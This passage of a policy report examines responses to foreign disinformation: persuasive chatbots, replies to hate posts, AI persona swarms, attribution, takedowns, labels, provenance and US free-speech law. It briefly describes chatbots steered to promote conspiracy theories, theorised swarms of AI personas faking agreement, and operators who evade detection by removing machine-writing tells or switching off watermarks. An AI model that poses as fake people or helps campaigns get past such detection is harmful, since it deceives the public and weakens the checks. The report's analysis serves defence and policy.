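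Simply telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the correction about as strong as before. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. These safeguards protect people who use a well-run chatbot, but a hostile operator can choose a model without them. Belief fell below its starting point after the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and corrected its claims, but a real target would have nobody to do this.

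### Replies to hateful posts

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk. On social media, a government or charity usually has to reply uninvited, often in front of other users. Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel tested such replies in a field experiment on X. They randomly assigned users who had posted hateful content to receive a reply tailored to their post by a language model, a generic reply, or no reply. Some replies appealed to empathy and others warned of the consequences of online hate. The generic warning reduced hateful posting, but the tailored replies did not and may have made it worse.

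The results may differ from those of the conspiracy experiments because people who believe in a conspiracy theory have reasons that a model can answer, while an ethnic insult may contain no factual claim. A stranger's reply that picks apart someone's words may also feel more like an attack than a standard notice does. Nobody has separated these explanations. The 2023 review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* found that replies written by people also had mixed results, reducing hate in some studies and encouraging it in others, depending on the speaker, the target and the approach.

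A government chatbot that people choose to open is safer than an automated account that corrects citizens under their own posts. Such an account would be closer to the State Department's Digital Outreach Team, whose replies seemed to draw more hostility towards the United States.

### Would a government's name weaken the effect?

No experiment appears to have compared a correcting chatbot labeled as a government's with the same chatbot under another label. Researchers have tested other labels, and their results only partly agree.

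Telling people that they are talking to a machine often makes little difference to how much it persuades them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot moved support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, and almost everyone remembered the label. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of 955 participants that the chatbot was a human expert and others that it was an AI tool, and found no significant difference. However, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that belief in health conspiracy theories fell by 12.9 points when people thought they were talking to a human and by only about 7 when they knew it was an AI.

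A ministry's name would also suggest that the chatbot is meant to change the user's mind. In the transparency experiment, disclosing an intention to persuade weakened persuasion. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told some participants about the chatbot's aim in advance, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't told. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to detect a loss of less than about half the effect.

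*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of a distrusted government. In it, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party. This warning reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28%. People who had read it wrote more and argued more, as one would expect if it had made them defensive.

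If a ministry's name weakened corrections as much as the warning did, a 13-point correction would shrink to about 9 points, still a good result for a short conversation. But that estimate covers only people who take part. The warning also made people less willing to repeat the exercise, and some citizens would never open a chat with the government. Extremist sympathisers might trust a ministry far less than an American voter trusts a company that seems to favour the other party.

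Health agencies have some experience of running chatbots openly. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, a paper about the World Health Organization's chatbot, cites a randomised trial in Argentina in which a two-way chatbot raised COVID-19 vaccination more than a one-way reminder did. It also cites an HPV vaccine trial in which a chatbot raised people's intentions to vaccinate at first but had no lasting advantage over ordinary public health material. People may accept vaccine advice from an official source and still reject its account of a war. A ministry could test this by randomly assigning people to the same chatbot under its own name or a charity's, then recording how many start a conversation and how many change their minds.

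### The argument about AI swarms

A chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI personas could avoid this limit by joining the communities where people already talk. Their case is largely theoretical, and some of its premises have much better support than others.

Software could plausibly run such a swarm. Researchers have built groups of agents that remember, plan and settle on shared habits, and operators already run networks of hundreds of fake accounts with some help from AI. Swarms might also evade today's detectors, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, but platforms can also check phone numbers, devices and payments, which better writing does not disguise.

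Their central premise is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could shift a community's views by faking agreement. They cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority could overturn a small group's convention once it made up about a quarter of the members. By that measure, the forty invented mothers could sway a parents' group with 120 real members, but a debate among a million people would need more than 300,000 personas. But participants in the experiment were agreeing on a name for a picture, and beliefs about a poisoned water supply or a political party may be much harder to shift.

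Swarms might also influence people indirectly, by filling the web with text that future AI models learn from. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. This pattern suggests its operators are publishing for web crawlers, but doesn't show how much any model has absorbed. In the most alarming step, which they present as a conditional forecast, swarms undermine trust in courts and election officials until emergency rule seems acceptable.

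Sceptics of such forecasts doubt that a larger supply of propaganda matters much. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023, before the swarm paper appeared, that people who want misinformation can already find plenty and most others see little of it. The French agency's thousands of unread articles fit their view. So does the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which weeks of hints from a familiar assistant hardly changed anyone's views. But that experiment used a single assistant, whereas a swarm would pose as many neighbours who happen to agree. None of the persuasion experiments described here tested that, so they can't settle whether the central premise is right.

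Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly AI swarms would beat hostile ones, because outrage often spreads better than calm correction and honest operators can't impersonate people. They would allow openly labelled AI agents to answer a hostile campaign, but call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would require independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. The American military's request for AI agents includes neither. They also want the agents to act only where someone has verified manipulation, since a flood of official replies could drown out the real people in a discussion too.

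## Exposure, takedowns, labels and provenance in use

A government that answers a hostile story needs people to listen and believe it. Naming whoever is behind the story, having platforms remove the accounts that spread it, or labeling where it came from requires less of the public. These responses work only if someone first finds out that an account is fake, who runs it, or how a video was made, and AI makes all of this harder.

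### Naming the operator

Analysts usually start from accounts or websites that behave too much alike. In March 2026 VIGINUM, the French agency that looks for foreign digital interference, found a new operation aimed at that month's municipal elections and called it Rokh Solis. Four of its websites shared technical features, and accounts that showed signs of being fake promoted them on four social networks, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. Such evidence shows that somebody is coordinating the sites. Identifying the government or company responsible takes further evidence, such as payment records, leaked documents or secret intelligence, which outsiders often can't check.

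France created VIGINUM in 2021 and gave it a narrow job. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, has said that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). It does not investigate French people or rule on whether a claim is true, because it is wary of comparisons with George Orwell's Ministry of Truth. If real parents started the rumour about the water plant on their own, VIGINUM would leave them alone, but it could act if the rumour came from forty fake accounts posing as mothers and run from abroad.

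In May 2025 the agency published a report on Storm-1516, the group behind the fake video in the Texas Senate race. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) counted 77 campaigns by the group since 2023. The group continued to operate after the report. Fifteen months later, The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) described fake documents and AI voices aimed at Raphaël Glucksmann and Édouard Philippe, two politicians running or likely to run for president. VIGINUM found four foreign operations in the March 2026 elections, and Dhiver told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that pro-Russian groups the agency already knew, Storm-1516 and Matriochka, ran two of them.

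The number of detected campaigns has also risen. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that VIGINUM had found more than 150 since March 2025, over twice as many as in the previous 18 months. *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, counted about a hundred operations against the presidential race since the summer. More campaigns, better detection and closer attention before an election would all push these numbers up, and the minister gave his figure while the Senate was examining a bill to strengthen the state's tools against interference. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 20 false claims by Storm-1516 in France between January 2025 and February 2026, with 194 million views in total. Most of that period came after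 VIGINUM had exposed the group, so exposure clearly didn't stop it. We can't tell from the count how many views the claims would have had if nobody had named the group.

Attribution has been more useful to other investigators. OpenAI first rated the Russian operation "Stop News" at Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add articles to those sites without permission. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category Two. VIGINUM also observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell sharply after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. This matched what OpenAI saw when the operators returned and continued their work with different methods.

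A warning can also help the person under attack. François Piquemal, a left-wing candidate in the March elections, faced unfounded allegations of paedophilia on Facebook. His lawyers said that France's election-protection network, which includes VIGINUM, had alerted them to suspected foreign interference (Euronews, 2026). After the result, he announced legal action to find out how interference might have affected the vote. An early alert gives a candidate time to respond, but a losing candidate can also use it to dispute the result, even if nobody can prove that the operation changed it.

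Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022 and within weeks had to respond to claims that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency traced the campaign to an Arabic-language website, and officials explained when the law allows social workers to take a child into care. Naming the source could correct the claim of a state plot, but it could do little for parents who had lost custody of a child and thought the decision unjust. In 2023, after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the government said that Russia-backed actors were spreading the false claim that the state supported the burnings. No published evaluation appears to show how either disclosure affected opinion in Sweden or the Middle East.

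The boldest use of attribution came before the event, when the United States and Britain published intelligence about Moscow's plans in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American officials said on 3 February that Russia meant to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. When a reporter, Matt Lee, asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, had none beyond the statement itself. The disclosures failed to deter the invasion. They may still have made Western governments and newsrooms less likely to believe a staged pretext, because they were expecting one. However, commercial satellite images of Russian troops massing at the border would have made people suspicious anyway. The film never caught on, either because the warning undermined it or because Moscow had already dropped the idea, so Alberto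 Fernandez's complaint about proving a negative applies here too.

### Advertising an obscure operation

Public exposure can give an unknown operation its first large audience, as news coverage did for "Welcome to ISIS Land". Some operators count on this publicity. The Matriochka group became known for emailing journalists and fact-checkers to ask them to verify its own fakes, which wastes their time and may lead them to publicise the story. Documents leaked in 2024 from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind copies of Western news sites, showed that it treated Western reports on its work as proof of success. The historian Thomas Rid argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the anxious coverage had helped the contractor more than its own posts. Eady and colleagues suspected something similar of the 2016 Twitter operation.

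The Breakout Scale offers a rough rule for when to speak publicly. If the invented mothers are still in one Facebook group, an official can tell the platform, the group's moderators and the ministry without telling the press. Once a regional newspaper has run the story, staying silent no longer protects anyone. The rule is hard to follow when a story jumps several categories in a day, and an official who keeps a foreign operation quiet before an election will look partisan if it comes out afterwards. A government can reduce the risk by describing the operator and the method without repeating the accusation.

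AI also removes some of the clues analysts rely on. In one "Stop News" video, a French caption contained a mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, and OpenAI concluded that nobody with good French had checked it. Better software will leave fewer mistakes. Operators can also build a publication history for a byline. Before one fake story in France, Storm-1516 had prepared 91 fake articles under the same byline. A language model could write those in an afternoon.

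### Takedowns and what comes back

Removing accounts can reduce what people see, and the best evidence comes from removals of accounts that had a following. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), by Stefan McCabe and colleagues, studied Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. Misinformation then fell, including among the removed users' followers. The riot ended and a new president took office in the same weeks, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the ban. *Disrupting hate* (2023), by Meta researchers Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, examined six cases in which Facebook removed hate groups' leading members. On average, the groups' audiences saw and posted less hateful content afterwards, although the people closest to the leaders reacted angrily at first.

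Most of the influence operations that AI companies have caught had no such audience to lose. When "Stop News" returned, its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos, which used an AI-generated newsreader, did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos on YouTube and 63,300 views for one TikTok clip. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had picked them up. The first ban may have delayed the operators, but nobody knows how large the audience would have been without it.

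A ban by an AI company takes away one tool but leaves the accounts on other platforms running. OpenAI banned a small network, probably from China, that was using ChatGPT to write posts against the Philippine president and Hong Kong democrats. Reporters at Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the same network still posting on X after the ban. X has since suspended many of the accounts. An operator who loses access altogether can also switch to an open-weight model. Criminals also learn from public discussion of AI text. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out the long dashes that readers see as a sign of machine writing, or deleted them by hand.

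Speed matters more than permanence when a story does most of its damage in a day. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) gives the sequence for the Texas video:

- On a Tuesday, an X account that was about a month old and had few followers posted two fake videos.
- Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.
- About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Researchers had seen all three spread Storm-1516's stories before.
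- Within 24 hours, the video had about 857,000 views.
- By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The other two had deleted their posts.

X acted quickly by industry standards, but only after most of the first day's audience had seen the video. The useful time to act was the twelve hours when only a new account and some bots were spreading it. At that stage, X could have acted without judging whether the accusation was true.

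The large accounts are a harder case. One had solicited paid partnerships on X, and Linvill says Russian operations increasingly pay influencers who know their audience. A rule against fake accounts doesn't cover a real American who posts a lie under his own name, whether for money or out of conviction. Removing him on a government's word would silence a citizen, and platforms can't easily see payments made elsewhere.

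### A hypothetical detector

Platforms use software to find fake accounts, but when fakes are rare, most of the accounts it flags can be real. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 100 million accounts, 0.1% of them fake, and that its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It would flag 95,000 fake accounts and 999,000 real ones.

- Fake accounts: 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000
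- Fakes the detector catches: 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000
- Real accounts it flags: 99,900,000 × 0.01 = 999,000
- Share of flagged accounts that are fake: 95,000 ÷ 1,094,000 ≈ 8.7%

A platform that banned everyone on the list would remove more than ten real people for every fake account. Checking each account for five minutes would take staff about 91,000 hours, or a year's work for 46 people. The reviewers might also do badly, since a well-written account posing as a mother looks much like a real mother's account.

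Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters.

| Assumption changed | Fakes caught | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 999,000 | 8.7% |
| AI helps fakes hide, and the detector catches only 50% | 50,000 | 999,000 | 4.8% |
| Ten times as many fakes (1% of accounts) | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of real accounts | 95,000 | 9,990 | 90% |

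Cutting false alarms by a factor of a hundred would turn a useless list of flagged accounts into a usable one, while catching the last 5% of fakes would add only 5,000 accounts to the total. A large increase in AI personas would also raise the odds that a flagged account is fake, but half the flagged accounts would still belong to real people.

Platforms reduce false alarms by looking at groups of accounts. One new parent who posts at odd hours is ordinary, but forty who joined in the same week from the same few devices are suspicious. Swarms of AI personas would be harder to group by their posts, but their operators would have to pay for separate devices, phone numbers and internet connections to keep the accounts from being linked. Platforms can also reduce the harm of false alarms by choosing milder penalties. Asking a flagged user to confirm a phone number briefly inconveniences a real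 person, whereas a wrongful ban a week before an election stops them from posting when they most want to be heard.

### Labels on state media and AI content

A label leaves the post up and adds a fact about it. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed Americans a YouTube page with a video of election misinformation from Russia's RT. Only labels prominent enough for people to notice reduced the video's effect.

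Twitter's labels on state media let researchers study labeling outside the laboratory. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Fan Liang, Qinfeng Zhu and Gabriel Miao Li, 2022) compared 49,926 tweets by 11 Chinese media accounts from before and after Twitter marked the accounts as state-affiliated. Sharing fell at once and stayed lower, especially for political news. But Twitter announced in the same month that it would stop recommending these accounts, so the study can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of fewer people seeing the tweets. Twitter, now X, dropped the labels in April 2023. NewsGuard reported that engagement with English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose by 70% over the next 90 days. This also suggests that the labels reduced engagement, but it can't separate the two effects either.

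State-media labels apply to outlets that governments openly own, so they would not have covered the invented International Burke Institute. A platform can label a hidden operator once somebody has identified it, and Jason Arnold, Amanda Wintersieck and Alexandra Reckendorf tested such labels in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (2021). Notices that identified a pseudonymous post as coming from a Russian government account made people less likely to believe it and pass it on. Attribution therefore seems to work better on the post itself than in an agency's report months later, but it has to be accurate and quick.

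Labels that say a post is AI-made have weaker effects than labels that say it is false, and they lower belief in true posts as well as false ones. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several kinds of label on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans. Every label lowered belief in the claim, but labels that only mentioned AI did little to change people's stated willingness to engage with the post. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on headlines with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a machine or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false.

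AI labels don't seem to make written arguments less persuasive. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans, policy messages were as persuasive with an AI label as without one, although nearly everyone believed the label. Labels also didn't affect how persuasive chatbots were in the transparency experiment. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a deepfake video of a confession still tended to influence people's judgment of the person's guilt, even when they accepted a warning that it was fake. So an AI label is a poor substitute for saying that a claim is false. A label may also hurt a refugee charity that used a model to translate an honest leaflet.

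### Provenance and the rules behind it

Under C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a record to the file of when and how someone made it and what they changed. The program signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file since. If the photographs of sick children had carried such a record, parents could have seen that the pictures were six years older than the water plant.

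A screenshot does not preserve an image's provenance record. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so viewers can't conclude anything from a missing one. A signed photograph of actors pretending to be ill would also pass the check. Watermarks, faint patterns that a generator hides in the image or sound itself, survive more editing, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can switch them off.

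Adoption depends on platforms showing viewers the credentials that files carry. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with these credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

Labelling laws have moved faster than the platforms. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give generators already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking rule. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. California set similar duties for the largest generators, also due to start in August 2026, and will require large platforms to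 display provenance data from 2027.

American federal law has no equivalent. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign material, and its authority covers candidates and their agents, not foreign states, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains. Several states require automated accounts to disclose that they are automated. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review counts these disclosure laws among them. The article favours a federal law against coordinated deception but acknowledges that the First Amendment's protection of anonymous political speech would make one hard to write.

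Such laws affect only people who comply with them, and Storm-1516 will not. They may clean up advertising and ordinary political campaigns, and if most files were labelled, unlabelled ones would look more unusual. X already provides a kind of provenance for accounts by showing a country on each profile. The account that first posted the Texas videos gave its location as the United States, and X added a notice that it might be using a proxy to disguise where it was. Most people who saw the videos got them from other accounts and had no reason to open that profile.

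### Warnings that lower trust in the truth

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that the political videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. The warnings did not help them spot manipulated videos. Officials who can't catch every fake risk the same effect if they warn everyone to be careful.

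*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Emma Hoes and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in milder form among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Whether a warning that lowers belief in both false and true posts does more good than harm depends partly on how many of the posts people normally see are false. Take a hypothetical voter who reads 100 posts, five of them false. She believes 40% of the false posts and 70% of the true ones. A warning lowers those figures to 30% and 67%, so on average she believes half a falsehood fewer and almost three truths fewer. By that count, the warning does more harm than good. It would still look successful in an experiment with equal numbers of true and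 false posts, because belief falls by 10 percentage points for false posts and only 3 for true ones. The count also treats every post as equally important, so the balance would change if the one falsehood she avoided believing was that polling stations had closed.

Results from newer experiments, including those on Google's prebunking videos, are more encouraging for lessons that teach something specific, although people wrongly flagged some honest posts. A ministry would do better to say "this recording of the water company is fake, and the supply is on" than to tell residents to distrust recordings.

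Distrust also helps politicians deny true scandals. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised when people read about the scandal, but not when they saw it on video. The researchers collected their data when convincing fake video was rarer, and people who have heard for years that any video might be AI may accept the excuse more readily.

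The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* lists "perception hacking" among the tactics that Americans should expect. In perception hacking, foreign operators promote claims of imaginary interference. A leader can spread the same doubt about elections. In July 2026 President Trump told Americans in a prime-time address that foreign powers could attack their election systems, and said China had tried to influence the 2020 vote. The article notes that he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots.

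### New centres in Europe

European governments are building institutions for this work. France adopted its first national strategy against foreign information manipulation in 2026, with measures running to 2030, and set up a network to coordinate the response before the March elections, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Poland has opened a national centre, Austria plans one, and France has added an "information strike force" to protect the reputation of French companies abroad, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports. Not all of these bodies follow VIGINUM's limits. The head of the Polish centre, Paweł Olszewski, has named a far-right Polish politician, Grzegorz Braun, as a threat to state security. He may have good grounds, but an agency that starts by naming a domestic politician can be accused of existing to help his opponents. The French strike force could end up countering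 unflattering claims about companies that are true.

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced the National Centre for Information Defence, which will "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state campaigns. He put the Kremlin's annual spending on manipulating information at about £1.3 billion and accused Russian agencies of copying the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. The spending figure indicates Moscow's ambition but is little evidence of its results.

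Martin reports that the Cabinet Office is leading the early work and that the centre could bring together efforts now scattered across departments. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, welcomed a more coherent response but hoped for an agency accountable to Parliament rather than a unit inside the Cabinet Office.

Nobody has yet said what "disrupt" means, and VIGINUM has no explicit mandate for it. Britain has used sanctions, seizures of web domains, police work and regulation against foreign networks, and its military hackers attacked Islamic State's propaganda operation. Britain also made foreign interference a specific crime in 2023. Prosecutors have found the offence hard to use because they must prove that somebody abroad directed the work, and a new centre could help most with that evidence. Seizing a server in another country or asking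 a platform to remove a British user's post is a much more serious power than publishing a report.

People already disagree about the boundary. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, welcomed the centre but warned that it leaves domestic misinformation untouched, according to *UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026). Online critics have attacked the centre as a censorship body, in what EU DisinfoLab calls a coordinated campaign. Some sympathetic analysts want the government to spell out what the centre will not do. Earlier British units had drawn complaints for monitoring critics. Limiting the centre to foreign operators who hide their identity would answer much of this criticism, though it would leave domestic rumours to others.

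The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm, aims with this work only to make operators doubt that their campaigns are worth the time and money, because Europe can't stop them, as EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas writes in the EEAS report for 2026. The same report found that the methods used against Moldova's elections in 2025 appeared in Armenia in 2026, so the operators had not yet been discouraged.

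### The American gap before the 2026 midterms

The United States, by contrast, cut back its work against foreign influence operations. On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, CBS News reported. The task force had sometimes passed information to social media companies, which could choose whether to use it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its duties to other offices. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations.

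The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had warned state election officials about foreign threats since 2018, lost about a third of its staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) adds that those who left reportedly included more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation. A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson told ProPublica that CISA had strayed from its legal mission into "electioneering instead of defending America's critical infrastructure". Part of the dispute is about whether these offices had policed Americans' speech. The cuts went beyond that complaint, because they also ended security checks of local election offices, which don't involve judging speech.

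CISA published an election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms and more than a month later than its department had promised. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026) reports that the 13-page plan named no specific threat that year from Russia, China or Iran. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security testing. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, described contact with the agency as "sporadic and irregular" and wanted its intelligence briefings back. The officials in both states are Democrats. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that some help had continued throughout, but he acknowledged the agency's cuts and had hired one of its departing election advisers.

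By November, the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts. Intelligence agencies were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but had difficulty getting what they knew to the people who run elections.

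Outsiders filled part of the gap. Clemson University, Graphika and a security company called Alethea analysed the Texas video within days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that some Democratic lawmakers asked technology companies to do more. But a county clerk facing a fake video of destroyed ballots needs somebody official to say quickly that it is fake and foreign. When such a video about Bucks County, Pennsylvania, appeared in October 2024, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office jointly attributed it to Russian actors the next day. Two years later, the teams responsible for such statements had shrunk or no longer existed. Nobody appears to have measured whether this changed how many voters believed a fake in 2026.

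The warnings that did reach the public came from one party. In October, two Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, told reporters about a classified assessment that Russia was trying to influence the midterms. They said Moscow was trying to damage their own party (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). NPR reported that, by their description, Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Republican voters had reason to discount a warning from the other side. A Republican might have convinced more of them, as in Berinsky's death-panel experiment, and so might an intelligence official who was not running for office.

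## Where responses became government overreach

Many of the American offices that warned about foreign fakes closed after critics accused them of censoring Americans. Outside the United States, lawyers usually judge such accusations by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. Article 19 allows a government to restrict speech only if the restriction passes four tests, and a response that fails any of them is overreach.

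- Legal basis: a published law must authorise the restriction, precisely enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. An official who phones Facebook and asks it to delete the posts about the water plant has no such law behind her.
- Legitimate aim: the treaty accepts only certain aims, such as protecting national security, public order, public health or other people's rights. Sparing the water minister embarrassment is not among them.
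- Necessity: the government must show a real threat and a direct connection between it and the speech. That is hard if the rumour has reached one parents' group and everyone is still drinking the water.
- Proportionality: the restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work. Removing forty fake accounts could pass, but removing every post that blames the plant could not.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2011 that governments may not generally ban mistaken opinions or wrong accounts of past events. A falsehood therefore has to threaten something specific before the state can act against it.

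### The White House and Facebook

In the United States, by contrast, the First Amendment protects most false statements, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. When officials are accused of jawboning, or pressuring companies to suppress speech, judges look for coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that officials may criticise speech and urge companies not to support it, but may not threaten the companies with punishment. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

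A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided the best-known jawboning case without ruling on whether any unlawful jawboning had taken place. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials over their contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The two sides interpreted the main facts very differently.

The strongest case for calling government pressure on platforms censorship is Samuel Alito's dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined. It focuses on the White House and Facebook. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of hiding how much vaccine misinformation it carried. His colleague Andy Slavitt wrote that the White House was considering "our options on what to do about it". In April Facebook told them that a video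 by the television host Tucker Carlson did not break its rules, so it would limit the video's reach but not remove it. Flaherty replied, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

That summer President Biden accused platforms of "killing people", and White House officials publicly discussed changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over users' posts. According to the Missouri Attorney General's Office, Facebook then wrote to the Surgeon General that it was "keen to find a way to deescalate".

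Facebook changed its rules and promised to remove groups that mostly pushed sensational claims about vaccine risks, while acknowledging that users' personal stories were often true. For several months it also removed posts suggesting that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. A Facebook executive later explained that the company was under pressure from "the administration and others to do more". The FBI and the Energy Department have since judged a laboratory accident the more likely origin, though without high confidence. The Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri (2024)* explains that Alito compared the campaign to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case in which a state commission had no power to ban books but frightened distributors into withdrawing them.

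The case for lawful information-sharing is also strong, especially for the other agencies. Facebook approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020 for reliable information about the virus, and platforms often asked it to check claims. The cybersecurity agency CISA passed on reports of false election information with a notice that it would not reward or punish a company for its decision. Platforms had been removing health misinformation since 2018 and sometimes refused White House requests. Nora Benavidez of Free Press, an American media policy advocacy group, argued that officials should be encouraged to give platforms facts about foreign interference, election integrity and threats of violence.

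Some of the evidence for a censorship system was also wrong. The trial judge had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the record showed that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating the president's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a form for such cases.

By the standards in *Vullo*, the White House came much closer to coercion than CISA did. Flaherty and Slavitt were angry, hinted at consequences and worked for a president with influence over antitrust enforcement. Facebook was clearly worried about displeasing them. The four-part test leads to a similar conclusion. Protecting public health was a legitimate aim, but no law authorised officials to demand the removal of lawful posts, and some of the speech Facebook restricted was true.

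### Why the court ruled on standing

The Supreme Court never reached that question because it ruled, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an injunction to restrain officials in future, so they also had to show that the injury was likely to happen again. For each official, at least one plaintiff had to show that a particular platform was likely to restrict their posts because of that official.

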